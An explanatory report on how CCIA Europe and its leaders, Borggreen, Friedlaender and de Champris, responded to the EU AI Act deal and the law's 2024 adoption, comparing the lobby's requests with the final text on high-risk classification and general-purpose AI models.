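# Christian Borggreen, CCIA Europe and the reaction to the EU AI Act deal and its 2024 adoption

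## Did Christian Borggreen comment on the AI Act deal, and who spoke for CCIA Europe?

Christian Borggreen made no known public comment on the December 2023 political agreement on the European Union's AI Act, or on the law's formal adoption in 2024. He had run CCIA Europe, the Brussels office of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, when the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, but Daniel Friedlaender had replaced him by the time of the deal. CCIA Europe's statement on the agreement quoted Friedlaender and Boniface de Champris, who handled AI policy for the office. When the member states' diplomats endorsed the final text in February 2024, the office quoted only de Champris.

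The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha writes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that regulators around the world had mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, while the EU opted for binding rules. The political agreement of December 2023 settled the main points of the law before negotiators had finished the full legal text, and CCIA Europe immediately complained that they had put speed ahead of quality.

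### The association and its members

CCIA is a not-for-profit trade association founded in 1972. Its main office is in Washington, with others in Brussels and the United Kingdom. The Brussels office opened in 2009 to represent members in EU policy making.

Meyer (2023), in *A lot of people aren't happy with Europe's new AI Act*, names Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple among those members, and Brussels Signal's *Not so smart* (2024) adds X. The association describes its membership more broadly, as large, medium and small companies ranging from equipment manufacturers to resellers and financial service firms, according to LobbyFacts' *Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA)*, which draws on the EU's lobby register. For 2018, CCIA declared lobbying costs of €400,000 to €499,999 and the equivalent of four full-time lobbyists. LobbyFacts flags both figures as unusually high and possibly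 overstated, and they are too old to show what the group spent on the AI Act.

The large members had a stake in the law because they develop AI as well as use it. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (2023), a report on lobbying over the Act, says AI is increasingly central to the business models of Google, Microsoft and Meta, and that Google called itself an "AI first company" in private meetings with the Commission. Under the 2021 proposal, they also risked fines of up to 6 percent of global revenue.

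### What the Act regulates

The Act regulates AI systems according to the risk their use poses, which EU institutions call a risk-based approach. *AI Act* (2024), the Council of the EU's press release on the final vote, says that the higher the risk of harm to society, the stricter the rules. Software that ranks job applicants is therefore subject to strict rules, while similar software that sorts holiday photographs is subject to almost none.

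The Act bans uses in the top tier. Shortly after the deal, *A GDPR for AI?* (2023) by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner (BCLP) listed these bans, which include social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities. The next tier is high-risk systems, which the Act allows only under strict requirements. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product or is used in an area listed in Annex III, which covers some uses in insurance and banking. A lighter tier covers chatbots and deepfakes, where the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with a machine or with artificial content. Most other AI systems face few or no new obligations.

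General-purpose AI models, or GPAI models, have rules of their own. These are models that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into many products, such as GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT at the time of the deal. They fit poorly into tiers based on use, since the developer of such a model cannot know everything that its customers will do with it. The Act therefore places duties on the model's provider directly:

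- The provider must keep technical documentation and give information to the companies that build the model into their own systems. EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace safety agency, lists the annexes that spell out both duties.
- Under Article 53 the provider must also respect copyright holders' reservations of rights and publish a detailed summary of the training content, as European Audiovisual Observatory's *AI Act greenlighted by the Council of the EU* explains.
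- If the model presents what the Act calls systemic risk, further duties apply, among them cybersecurity measures and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.

Fully open-source models get lighter treatment. The Commission's original proposal had no separate chapter on general-purpose models, so Borggreen's 2021 remarks responded to a proposal without the rules that later drew some of CCIA Europe's strongest objections.

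### How the Act became law

The Commission drafts EU laws, but the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have to agree on them. Each first adopts its own position. Their negotiators then meet with the Commission in private, in a trilogue, to work out a common text. Any agreement they reach is provisional, because technical staff and lawyers still have to finish the wording, the member states' diplomats have to check it, and both Parliament and the Council must vote on it.

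The three institutions spent six months negotiating the AI Act at this stage, according to *EU Lawmakers Clinch Deal on Landmark Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2023) from EPIC, an American privacy group. The talks stalled in the last month, partly over exceptions for law enforcement and national security. The final round opened with a 22-hour session, Michigan Public (2023) reported, and resumed on Friday morning. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, reported that the round took more than 37 hours in total and ended shortly before midnight on 8 December. The Economist's *Europe, a laggard in AI, seizes the lead in its regulation* says the negotiations lasted until the early hours of 9 December, which is why both dates are given for the deal.

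European Sources Online, a documentation service, gives most of the dates in this sequence:

- April 2021: the Commission proposed the Act.
- 6 December 2022: the Council adopted its position.
- 14 June 2023: Parliament adopted its position, and the trilogue began the same day.
- 8–9 December 2023: the negotiators reached the political agreement.
- 2 February 2024: the member states' diplomats endorsed the final wording.
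- 13 March 2024: Parliament approved the Act.
- 21 May 2024: the Council gave its final approval.
- 13 June 2024: the two institutions signed the Act, a month before its publication in the Official Journal on 12 July.
- 1 August 2024: the Act entered into force.

The AI Act entered into force before all its rules applied. KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024) gives the original schedule, under which the bans applied from 2 February 2025 and the Act as a whole from 2 August 2026, with some exceptions. In July 2026, an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed some of the deadlines.

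### What Borggreen said about AI rules

According to *Christian Borggreen*, a profile by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, Borggreen worked at the United Nations before running digital policy advocacy for the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU from 2008 to 2010, and then advised the US Mission to the EU. CCIA (2014) announced on 21 July that it had hired him as Director of International Digital Economy Policy, covering digital trade, internet governance and data. He started in August, and by February 2020 he was a vice president and head of the Brussels office.

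He was therefore in place while the Commission was deciding what kind of AI law to propose. In January 2020 CCIA sent the Commission a letter in which Borggreen recommended targeted intervention instead of a single set of rules for all AI, and asked regulators to concentrate on the most sensitive applications and sectors, such as public health. The Commission's White Paper on AI, published on 19 February, included the option of mandatory testing for high-risk applications before they could enter the EU market. Borggreen responded in friendly, general terms in a statement from CCIA (2020) on the whole package of digital strategies, welcoming the Commission's "laudable ambitions" and its plan to assess its ideas carefully and consult.

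His most detailed known comments came on 12 June, when CCIA (2020) filed its response to the Commission's consultation. The Commission was considering having high-risk AI systems assessed before they reached the market, possibly through outside testing, inspection or certification. CCIA wanted companies to test their own systems against EU requirements, with authorities intervening only afterwards and in limited circumstances. Borggreen asked for a "more nuanced and proportionate definition" of high-risk AI. He also warned that a slow approval process could lead European startups to launch elsewhere, a concern CCIA Europe raised again after the 2023 deal.

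The proposal came in April 2021, about three weeks after CCIA sent the Commission another set of recommendations. Borggreen said the group was encouraged by the risk-based approach. He hoped the Commission would clarify and narrow the text to spare developers and users unnecessary red tape, and added that "regulation alone will not make the EU a leader in AI."

That is qualified support for the Commission's design, from a lobby that had asked for something similar fifteen months earlier. It does not show what Borggreen thought of the negotiated law, which had gained a chapter on general-purpose models and changes from both Parliament and the Council. His earlier request for clarification is not a comment on the deal either, even though CCIA Europe was still complaining about unclear rules in 2024.

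### The change of leadership in 2023

Borggreen still led CCIA Europe in early 2023. On 11 January, CCIA quoted him as Senior Vice President and Head of CCIA Europe in a notice about staff changes (CCIA, 2023). On 7 February, still in that role, he welcomed two new colleagues, including de Champris, whom CCIA had hired to expand its work on AI (CCIA, 2023). De Champris came from a public affairs agency and had earlier worked in the Commission's Legal Service, according to Lexxion's speaker biography, *Boniface de Champris*.

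Four months later, when Parliament adopted its position on 14 June, the association quoted only de Champris in its press release, CCIA's *AI Act* (2023). The group accused Parliament of a "clear departure" from the original risk-based approach. It objected mainly that the amendments extended the requirements for high-risk systems to many useful applications with little or no risk. It also wanted the law to stay neutral between technologies, and urged negotiators not to single out innovative systems "only because they attract a lot of media attention." It named no product, but this was the summer after ChatGPT's release, and Parliament had just added rules for foundation models, an earlier term for roughly the same thing as GPAI models.

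De Champris's own comments were milder than the headline, according to which lawmakers had abandoned the risk-based approach altogether. He said that the EU was set to lead in regulating AI but that its lead in innovation "still remains to be seen," much the same point that Borggreen had made in 2021. Borggreen had asked for rules aimed at the most sensitive applications, and in 2023 the group was still asking for rules on specific applications that pose a clear threat. But the text under discussion had changed, and CCIA Europe now treated the Commission's 2021 proposal, which it had once wanted narrowed, as the standard from which Parliament had departed.

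Borggreen may still have been head of the office that day. The Org's online profile, *Christian Borggreen*, dates his move to Akamai Technologies, which runs a large content delivery network, to July 2023. The month may be wrong, because the profile also gives him a CCIA title that does not match the one CCIA used. Business Software Alliance's *Tech-à-Tech Featuring Akamai’s Christian Borggreen* (2025), a video about internet infrastructure and cyberattacks, confirms the job. It introduces him as Akamai's head of public policy for Europe, the Middle East, Africa and Latin America, but gives no starting date. No later remark of his on the AI Act is known, although a social media post could easily have been missed.

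CCIA (2023) announced Friedlaender's appointment on 20 September, without mentioning his predecessor. If the July date is right, the office had gone about two months without a permanent head, or at least without announcing one. It continued to work on AI in the meantime. *Tech Policy Group CCIA Speaks Out Against AI Regulation* (Neenan, 2023) reported on 12 September that a CCIA policy director had criticized planned AI rules in both the EU and the United States.

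Friedlaender had spent more than 20 years in public affairs, some of them representing the recording industry. From 2016 he had run the Brussels office of the broadcaster Sky. On his appointment, he said that he came from heavily regulated sectors and that rules should not be "an extra layer of red tape." He arrived three months into the trilogue, which ended less than three months later.

On 9 December he and de Champris gave the association's view of the deal in CCIA's *AI Act Negotiations Result in Half-Baked EU Deal* (2023). Michigan Public, reporting the agreement the same day, also quoted Friedlaender as head of the European office. In February 2024 de Champris, by then a senior policy manager, gave CCIA's response to the diplomats' endorsement. CCIA later promoted him to AI Policy Lead and credited him with a central role in its work on the Act's implementation and the accompanying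 codes of practice.

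## Why did CCIA Europe say the AI Act was rushed?

CCIA Europe said that negotiators had announced a deal on the AI Act while important details were still missing, and that they had added major rules late in the talks without studying their effects. The negotiators did hurry the final round, but the law took three years from proposal to adoption, and both Parliament and the member states had the finished text when they voted.

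### The statement of 9 December 2023

CCIA Europe published its reaction the day after negotiations ended, under a headline calling the deal "half-baked." Friedlaender said that speed seemed to have prevailed over quality, with "potentially disastrous consequences for the European economy" that could reach far beyond the AI sector. De Champris said the Act lacked the ambition of European startups and might chase away the champions the EU wanted to empower. CCIA also credited the negotiators with hard work and several improvements to the Commission's text, including a way for developers to show that a system does not pose a high risk.

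Some of the group's claims were factual. It said that the agreement lacked important details, that negotiators had not discussed many critical parts in depth, and that certain low-risk systems would now face strict requirements without further justification. Details were indeed missing, as Meyer wrote two days later that they still had to emerge. European Digital Rights, a campaign group with very different worries about the law, expected "the devil" to be in the coming technical drafts. Outsiders can't easily check how deeply the negotiators discussed anything, because trilogues are private.

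CCIA's claim that the deal largely departed from the Commission's risk-based approach is a matter of interpretation. Social Europe's *The AI Act*, which criticized the deal as "deregulation in disguise," said it kept the original approach. So did BusinessEurope, the European employers' confederation, when Parliament voted in March.

In the rest of its statement, CCIA predicted that the Act would slow innovation and said it could cause an exodus of European AI companies and talent. It gave no figures or dates, so these forecasts cannot be proven wrong. Jeannette Gorzala of the European AI Forum, which represents AI entrepreneurs, expected the opposite. Meyer quoted her as saying that the provisions for smaller companies would "fortify and empower" European AI startups.

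Any test of the exodus forecast would also have to account for companies that were leaving anyway. *Balancing EU Digital Regulation* (2024), a post on CCIA's own policy blog, the Disruptive Competition Project, noted that about 30 percent of Europe's "unicorns," startups worth over a billion dollars, moved their headquarters abroad between 2008 and 2021. The AI Act did not yet exist, so it can't have caused those moves.

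### The statement of 2 February 2024

Eight weeks later, when the member states' diplomats endorsed the final wording, de Champris was calmer. In the statement from CCIA Europe (2024), he called the endorsement an important step towards adoption, but complained that the declaration of "victory" in December had been premature. He said that many rules remained unclear despite efforts to improve the text, and that they could slow the development of AI applications in Europe. He therefore considered proper implementation crucial, and offered the group's support to the EU institutions, national regulators and the Commission's new AI Office.

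He did not mention an exodus or an economic disaster. By then the text was nearly final, and a lobby group had more to gain from influencing the guidelines and standards that would follow.

No known CCIA Europe statement addresses Parliament's vote of 13 March 2024 or the Council's vote of 21 May. It is unclear whether the group commented when the Act entered into force in August.

### Friedlaender's argument about rushed deals

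Later in February, Friedlaender made the charge of haste most fully in *Europe's Rush to Regulate Tech*, an op-ed for the Disruptive Competition Project that treats the AI Act as one case among several. In his account, negotiators strike a provisional deal, announce success and then significantly change the legal text with little public scrutiny. He thought they often reached agreement by using open-ended language that each side could interpret differently.

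He said that the AI Act deal contained new rules and concepts outside the mandates Parliament and the Council had given their negotiators. He also said that nobody had carried out an impact assessment, a study of a measure's likely costs and benefits, for the changes made to the Commission's proposal. By his reading, a 2016 agreement on better law-making committed the institutions to such assessments for "substantial amendments".

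His other examples included the Data Act, which he said negotiators had patched together as a self-imposed six-month deadline approached, and the Platform Work Directive, a law on gig workers. The Spanish presidency of the Council declared victory on that directive in December 2023, but member states then rejected the deal. By contrast, every member state endorsed the AI Act agreement less than two months after negotiators reached it.

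### How rushed was the deal?

The final round of talks supports Friedlaender's view. It lasted more than 37 hours, and Social Europe counted 21 critical issues still open when it began, which left an average of less than two hours for each. Meyer pointed out that the negotiators also had a reason to hurry, because the approaching European elections could have derailed the law if the talks had slipped into 2024.

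EU negotiators announced the AI Act deal while the text was still being drafted, and even specialists had to describe its contents tentatively. In *Technical efforts underway to push AI Act across the finish line*, the law firm Bird & Bird wrote that the new obligations for general-purpose AI appeared to cover what earlier drafts had called foundation models.

CCIA's main example of a late change was the split between basic duties for all general-purpose models and additional duties for those with systemic risk. The second part of the Disruptive Competition Project's *Towards Smarter EU Tech Rules*, a later series on the CCIA blog, says this two-tier approach appeared "suddenly" and at the last moment, without scrutiny.

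The complaint is only partly fair. Parliament had proposed rules for foundation models by June 2023, and the Disruptive Competition Project had attacked them as too strict in an earlier post. On 23 November, about two weeks before the deal, DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint statement* (2023) listed foundation models and general-purpose AI as one of two remaining sticking points. Large technology companies had also been lobbying on the question. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported in *Byte by byte* (2023) that they used the trilogue period to try to avoid or minimise regulation of these models, and that they had disproportionate and often top-level access to officials that year.

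So the industry had months to argue over whether the EU should regulate such models, but much less time to examine the two-tier design. The Commission's original impact assessment could not have covered that design because the 2021 proposal did not include it. This is the best evidence for CCIA's complaint, but it concerns only one part of the law.

The whole procedure was slow. The deal came more than two and a half years after the proposal, and officials then spent eight weeks turning it into a finished text.

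Accounts differ on how much changed in those weeks. The French news site Electron Libre, summarising Friedlaender's op-ed, reported that negotiations on fundamental points continued until the end of January. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* cites a source as saying there were few last-minute changes. Both can be true if the source meant only the final days. If fundamental points did stay open until late January, the December announcement was premature, as de Champris said, but officials also had weeks after the marathon session to settle them.

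France and Germany used the interval to press for lighter rules on the most powerful models. Germany dropped its resistance on 30 January. France followed after securing regular updates to the threshold above which a model may count as a systemic risk. It also secured a reference to business secrecy in one of the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before a law's articles. According to Agence Europe, France also planned to watch closely how the Commission drafted the delegated acts, binding measures that fill in or adjust parts of the law. Some of the argument about powerful models had therefore been postponed. The German internet industry association eco (2024) reported that the diplomats' approval on 2 February was unanimous.

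Parliament approved the Act by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and many members praised the quality of the text in the debate, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament welcomes progress represented by agreement on legislation on artificial intelligence* (2024). Agence Europe's *EU Council officially adopts AI Act* (2024) reports that ministers voted for it unanimously on 21 May.

Large majorities show political support, but legislators can approve a hurried text as readily as a careful one. The dates are better evidence against haste, because Parliament voted 14 weeks after the deal and nearly six weeks after diplomats had endorsed the final wording. But lawyer-linguists still had to correct errors and translate the text after that vote, according to IAPP's *European Parliament approves landmark AI Act, looks ahead to implementation*. Laura Caroli, a policy adviser in Parliament,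 had wanted this last step to go faster.

Opponents of the technology companies also complained of haste, though they did not necessarily agree with CCIA Europe on what more time would have improved. According to Brussels Signal's *‘Digital enforcer’ Breton takes a bow as European Parliament approves AI Act*, the Left group in Parliament said that the EU, "in a rush" to have the first AI regulation, had put the interests of Big Tech above citizens' safety.

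### How other trade groups reacted

Two other technology associations responded to the December deal much as CCIA did. In DIGITALEUROPE's *A milestone agreement, but at what cost* (2023), Director General Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl said that a "last-minute attempt to regulate foundation models" had overturned the risk-based approach. She expected companies to spend money on lawyers instead of AI engineers.

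Unlike CCIA, DIGITALEUROPE gave a figure for compliance costs, about €300,000 for a company of 50 people. The estimate came from a study supporting the Commission's impact assessment, so it is of little use for judging the late rules on foundation models that Bonefeld-Dahl was criticising.

DOT Europe (2023), which represents internet companies, was also disappointed by what it saw as a significant departure from the risk-based approach. It urged policymakers not to neglect technical discussions "for the sake of speed." DOT Europe was warning about the weeks ahead, whereas Friedlaender thought speed had already damaged the law.

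BusinessEurope and BSA, the enterprise software association, commented on Parliament's vote in March, when they had a finished text to judge. BusinessEurope (2024) approved of the Act's risk-based framework and said it would prevent national laws from diverging. It worried about legal certainty because so much depended on secondary legislation and guidelines that did not yet exist. It also asked whether AI investment in the EU would reach the €30 billion to €65 billion the Commission had assumed for 2025. BSA's *Closer and Stronger* (2024) simply commended Parliament and promised to help with implementation, without complaining about speed.

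The groups agreed most closely on implementation. In February, Mangin's *AI Act, several sectoral organisations stress importance of ensuring proper implementation* quoted both CCIA and BSA as saying that much depended on what came next. In December, CCIA had stood out for forecasting an exodus and harm to the wider economy, but it was not the most radical critic. Meyer also quoted Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that several CCIA members help to fund, as saying that lawmakers should have paused all AI legislation until they better understood the technology.

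### Breton's reply

Thierry Breton, the European Commissioner for the internal market, answered the law's critics on social media after Parliament's vote. "We are regulating as little as possible – but as much as needed!" he wrote. Brussels Signal also quoted him as saying "Democracy one, Lobby zero."

Breton was answering the complaint that the law went too far. He did not address the complaint about speed or name CCIA. If anything, his celebrations fitted Friedlaender's argument that the EU cared more about being first to regulate AI than about doing it best. On the night of the deal, Breton had called it historic because the EU was the "very first continent" to set clear rules for AI.

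### From the AI Act to all EU tech law

In October 2024, as a new Commission prepared to take office, CCIA Europe's *New EU Tech Chiefs Face Burning Questions* (2024) announced a Guide to Effective EU Tech Regulation and a policy "blueprint" for the next five years. According to CCIA Europe's *Smarter EU Tech Regulation in Three Steps* (2025), the 16-page Guide sets out nine best practices for preparing, scrutinising, implementing and enforcing EU laws. One of its main demands extends Friedlaender's complaint about the AI Act to every law. It says any new concept should undergo a rigorous impact assessment, even if it first appears during a trilogue.

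CCIA Europe's blueprint *EU Digital Innovation* (2024) described the AI Act as "too broad and too soon." It proposed letting the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the Commission's impact assessments, veto "unnecessary or incoherent rules" at every stage up to the last amendment. The Board is part of the Commission, so the veto would let appointed experts block changes made by the elected Parliament.

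To support its case, CCIA said that the EU had adopted more than 70 new tech rules since 2019. In a December 2024 blog post on digital regulation, it put the total at around 45 at the end of 2019 and 98 in 2024, and called this 30 percent annual growth. Growth from 45 to 98 over five years is closer to 17 percent a year, which is still fast.

A year later came CCIA Europe's *Position Paper on the European Commission’s Digital Simplification Efforts* (2025), which contains 13 recommendations. One of them asks lawmakers to avoid three "legislative patterns":

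- **One-size-fits-all and asymmetric rules.** CCIA objects to general rules that ignore differences between businesses, and also to rules that target particular companies. One example is the Digital Markets Act, which extends data-portability duties to online retail.
- **Rushed timelines.** Laws take effect before the necessary guidance and standards exist and before the authorities are ready. The AI Act is CCIA's "clear example," because key provisions were due to apply from August 2026 while essential standards would not be complete until the middle of that year.
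- **Unnecessary rules made without evidence or transparency.** Here CCIA repeats its complaint about fundamental changes that emerge late in trilogues, and adds that the public never sees the compromise amendments drafted by members of Parliament.

In 2023 Friedlaender accused negotiators of agreeing the AI Act too quickly. By 2025 CCIA's main complaint was that companies would have to comply with it too soon. The later complaint is easier to check, because anyone can compare a deadline with the date a standard appears. CCIA's objection to asymmetric rules also suits its largest members, since such rules tend to single out the biggest companies.

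To address these complaints, CCIA proposed requiring an impact assessment and a proportionality test for any substantial change to a proposal, and publishing all key documents at each stage of negotiation. It wanted the EU to postpone any new proposal that overlapped with existing law until authorities had properly implemented and enforced that law. It also proposed a "stop-the-clock" mechanism to delay a law's application until companies had had enough time with the finished standards.

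Other business groups wanted some of the same things. DIGITALEUROPE (2024) had already proposed reforming the 2016 agreement on better law-making and giving the Regulatory Scrutiny Board a new role.

Most of these reforms would make legislation slower, but CCIA did not always want that. In November 2025, after the Commission had proposed amendments to simplify the AI Act and postpone some deadlines, CCIA Europe (2025) urged Parliament and the Council to speed up the legislative process. It had a practical reason, since the August 2026 deadline would take effect unless they agreed to postpone it first. Still, the group was more willing to accept speed when a law reduced its members' obligations. But in March 2026, responding to a Commission consultation on digital rules, CCIA Europe (2026) again asked for mandatory impact assessments of late-stage changes.

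The Commission presented its own plan for simpler and better-enforced laws in late April 2026. In *The EU wants smarter, tech-forward lawmaking. Experts say it's not enough*, Markeviciute (2026) warned that vague timelines, broad exceptions for urgent cases and understaffed national administrations could keep the plan from achieving its aims.

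## Which rules did CCIA Europe find unclear or excessive?

CCIA Europe objected most to the rules for general-purpose models, the breadth of the high-risk list and the wording of several bans. It named few provisions in its public reactions to the deal, so the detail here comes from its earlier position paper, *Towards a balanced and future-proof AI Act*. CCIA Europe published the paper in July 2023, a month after the trilogue began, with 12 recommendations for the negotiators. It is reasonable to infer that the group was still unhappy in December about the points where the final text did not meet its requests.

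CCIA liked parts of both drafts that the negotiators were working from. It preferred the Council's approach to general-purpose AI because that text concentrated on high-risk uses. It also liked Parliament's clearer distinction between the companies that develop AI systems, the companies that deploy them and the people who use them.

### How the requests compare with the final text

The table sets CCIA's main requests against the Act as adopted in 2024.

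| What CCIA wanted | What the Act provides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on GPAI models only in connection with high-risk uses | Article 53 imposes duties whatever the use, and Article 55 adds more for models with systemic risk | Refused |
| No compulsory public summary of training data | Article 53(1)(d) requires a summary | Refused |
| A high-risk test limited to significant risks, with a definition of "significant risk" and official guidelines | Article 6 contains exemptions and requires guidelines, but the Act does not define "significant risk" | Partly met |
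| No compulsory notification when a provider considers a listed system low-risk | The provider need not notify a national authority, but must register the system in an EU database | Partly met |
| No high-risk label for the recommender systems of very large platforms | Annex III does not include them | Met |
| "Performance" instead of "behaviour" in the entry on task allocation at work | Annex III, point 4(b), keeps "behaviour" | Refused |
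| Narrower bans on biometric systems and emotion recognition | Article 5 keeps bans on both, but with a narrower scope | Partly met |
| No ban on exporting prohibited systems | The Act contains no such ban | Met |
| An exemption for all systems and models already on the market, unless companies substantially modify them | Article 111 gives most high-risk systems similar treatment, but older GPAI models must comply by August 2027 | Partly met |

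The legislators therefore met two of the nine requests, partly met four and refused three. Some of these classifications are debatable. Prior notification could count as a win for CCIA, because a provider can register a system without waiting for approval. CCIA had feared that notifications would overload national authorities and cause deadlocks. The tally also gives every request the same weight, although a company that trains large models probably cared far more about the first row than about the export ban.

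The final high-risk rules give only limited support to CCIA's claim in December that the deal largely departed from the Commission's risk-based approach. The Commission's 2021 proposal treated every system in Annex III as high-risk, without the exemptions that the final Act allows. It also covered all task allocation at work, whereas the final text covers only allocation based on individual behaviour or personal traits. So even where the legislators refused CCIA's wording, their rule was narrower than the Commission's. CCIA had a better case on general-purpose models and on the new bans on emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, none of which were in the original proposal.

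CCIA got much of what it wanted even on the bans. Parliament had voted to prohibit all real-time remote biometric identification in public places, and the group warned that this could outlaw voice assistants. The final ban covers only use by law enforcement. The Act also defines remote identification as identifying people without their active involvement, which hardly applies to voice assistants because people actively talk to them.

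Another of CCIA's examples was software that wakes a driver who is dozing off. Under Recital 18 of the Act, fatigue counts as a physical state, not an emotion. The ban on emotion recognition at work and in education also has an exception for medical and safety reasons. The Act prohibits using biometric categorisation to infer matters such as race, political opinions and sexual orientation, but not age. CCIA wanted companies to be able to estimate age to protect children online.

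CCIA Europe wanted only transparency duties for low-risk emotion recognition, for example in media analysis or user feedback. But the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat emotion recognition outside work and education as high-risk unless one of the Act's exemptions applies.

The final Act left out two of Parliament's proposals that CCIA had opposed, both aimed specifically at its largest members. One would have labelled the recommender systems of very large social media platforms as high-risk. The other would have made companies designated as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act register every high-risk system they used. CCIA argued that the size of a provider has no bearing on the risk of its system. That goes too far, because a faulty recommender system does more harm on a platform with 100 million users than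 on one with a thousand. CCIA had a stronger argument in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which already required very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their recommender systems. It made the same point about AI systems intended to influence elections, but the legislators kept those on the high-risk list.

Two more of CCIA's requests succeeded with less controversy. The high-risk entry on credit scoring does not cover software for detecting financial fraud, and a company that modifies a system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. CCIA also wanted deployers, the companies that use AI systems in their work, to carry the main obligations for high-risk uses, but the Act places most of those obligations on providers.

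### How Article 6(3) decides what is high-risk

The high-risk test matters to far more companies than the rules on large models do. CCIA supported exemptions from the Annex III list, but warned that they would help little if the list itself was vague. The European Commission's *Article 6*, an official online copy of the provision, sets out the rules. A provider has to work through them in four steps:

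1. It checks whether the system's intended purpose appears in Annex III. The annex lists particular uses in eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. A provider cannot take a system off the list just by adding human supervision.
2. If the use is on the list, the provider looks for an exemption. There are four, and one is enough. They cover systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already completed, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it, or carry out a preparatory task for an assessment.
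3. The provider checks whether the system profiles people, which means using personal data automatically to evaluate things such as their work performance, reliability or behaviour. If it does, the system is always high-risk and no exemption applies.
4. A provider that relies on an exemption must document its assessment before the system reaches the market, and register the system in the EU database. National authorities can ask to see the assessment.

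The 2026 amendments simplified the registration but kept it, as the European Parliament and Council considered it crucial for market surveillance and public accountability.

Small differences in function can change whether software is exempt. In the European Commission's examples, software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for performs a narrow procedural task, but software that scores or ranks them does not, because it makes a value judgement that can affect the decision. A writing assistant that polishes a manager's finished promotion report can remain exempt if it does not change the manager's conclusions.

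Article 6(3) also says that an exempt system must not pose "a significant risk of harm." CCIA had wanted significant risk defined by factors such as severity, probability and duration. According to the draft guidelines, however, a system that meets one of the four conditions needs no separate assessment of harm, though the Commission says providers must read the conditions narrowly. A company therefore has to show that its recruitment software meets one of the conditions, and cannot argue that the software is harmless in general. This is less generous than CCIA's version, but probably easier to apply.

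### The call-centre example

CCIA's paper said that the entry on task allocation was too broad. It gave the example of software that routes calls to workers according to their language skills or location, which it said the entry would mistakenly classify as high-risk. The final entry covers systems that allocate tasks "based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics," so whether it covers this software depends on whether a worker's language skills or location count as any of these.

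Location is the easier case because the European Commission distinguishes personal traits from neutral, external facts that determine whether someone can do the task. Its draft says that a system assigning deliveries by geographical proximity should generally not be high-risk. The same reasoning should cover a call centre that sends calls to the nearest office. CCIA's second example, railway companies that schedule staff according to employees' preferences, also seems not to be high-risk, because the draft excludes allocation based on availability that workers enter themselves.

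The treatment of language skills is less clear. Software that only checks for a recorded qualification in Polish is doing something similar to checking for a forklift permit, which the draft gives as an objective job requirement. But the draft also says supposedly neutral criteria must not stand in for nationality or ethnicity. Software that guessed which workers spoke Polish from their surnames or birthplaces would fail that condition.

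Even if language counts as a personal characteristic, the provider could argue that matching a caller to a recorded skill is a narrow procedural task. That argument might work if the software only reads a list. If the software listens to workers and rates their fluency, it is evaluating their ability to do a job, which looks like profiling and would rule out any exemption.

Many real call centres would want to go further and send the most valuable calls to the workers with the best customer ratings or fastest response times. Such a system is clearly on the list, because the draft treats punctuality, responsiveness and performance ratings as personal traits or characteristics. The draft also describes a shift scheduler that uses similar data as high-risk, with no exemption available.

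So CCIA was right that the Act's wording does not settle its example. The Commission's draft resolves much of the problem in CCIA's favour, but it is not binding and appeared nearly three years after the position paper. CCIA's proposal to replace "behaviour" with "performance" had a drawback, because it might have excluded systems that penalise couriers for declining shifts, which the Commission regards as evaluating behaviour.

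### Should the law regulate models or their uses?

CCIA objected to the GPAI rules because it thought a technology was only as risky as its use. The same language model can summarise meeting notes or screen job applicants, and CCIA wanted special duties only for uses like screening applicants. It pointed out that "general-purpose AI" could even include simple models that recognise straight lines and basic shapes. It also thought the company deploying a model was better placed to understand the context. For example, it argued that transparency and content-safety measures would work better in ChatGPT than in the underlying GPT-3 model.

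CCIA Europe opposed Parliament's plan to make providers of foundation models identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. These duties went well beyond what Parliament required for high-risk systems, and CCIA Europe considered some of them unworkable. It did accept that model providers should give technical documentation and assistance to the companies building on their models.

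The legislators regulated the models as well. Tristan Marcelin's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service, describes the Act as regulating AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose AI (GPAI) models according to their capabilities. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities," and so to present systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can try to show that it does not present systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as presenting such risk.

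The Act's recitals explain why the legislators chose to regulate AI models before they are put to a high-risk use. A single model can become part of many products, so its flaws or dangerous capabilities can spread to all of them. The recitals mention help with developing chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. Annex III covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, so it would miss most of these dangers, including a criminal's use of a chatbot to write malware. Companies that build on a model also have limited ways to find out how its developer trained it.

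That is a good reason to regulate some models directly, but it does not show that 10^25 operations is the right threshold. Computing power only roughly measures capability, which only roughly measures danger. A small model trained on specialised biological data could be more hazardous than a much larger one used mostly to write marketing copy. The legislators partly allowed for this by making the threshold a presumption and letting the Commission change it.

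CCIA's alternative had a more obvious weakness. The group wanted to exempt providers that prohibited high-risk uses in their instructions and providers that used a model only in their own services. The first exemption would have let a company avoid duties largely through its terms of use. The second could have covered a model inside a search engine or social network with hundreds of millions of users, although CCIA said the risks in such cases "remain very low." According to Recital 97 of the Act, the model rules still apply when a company puts its own model into a product it offers to others.

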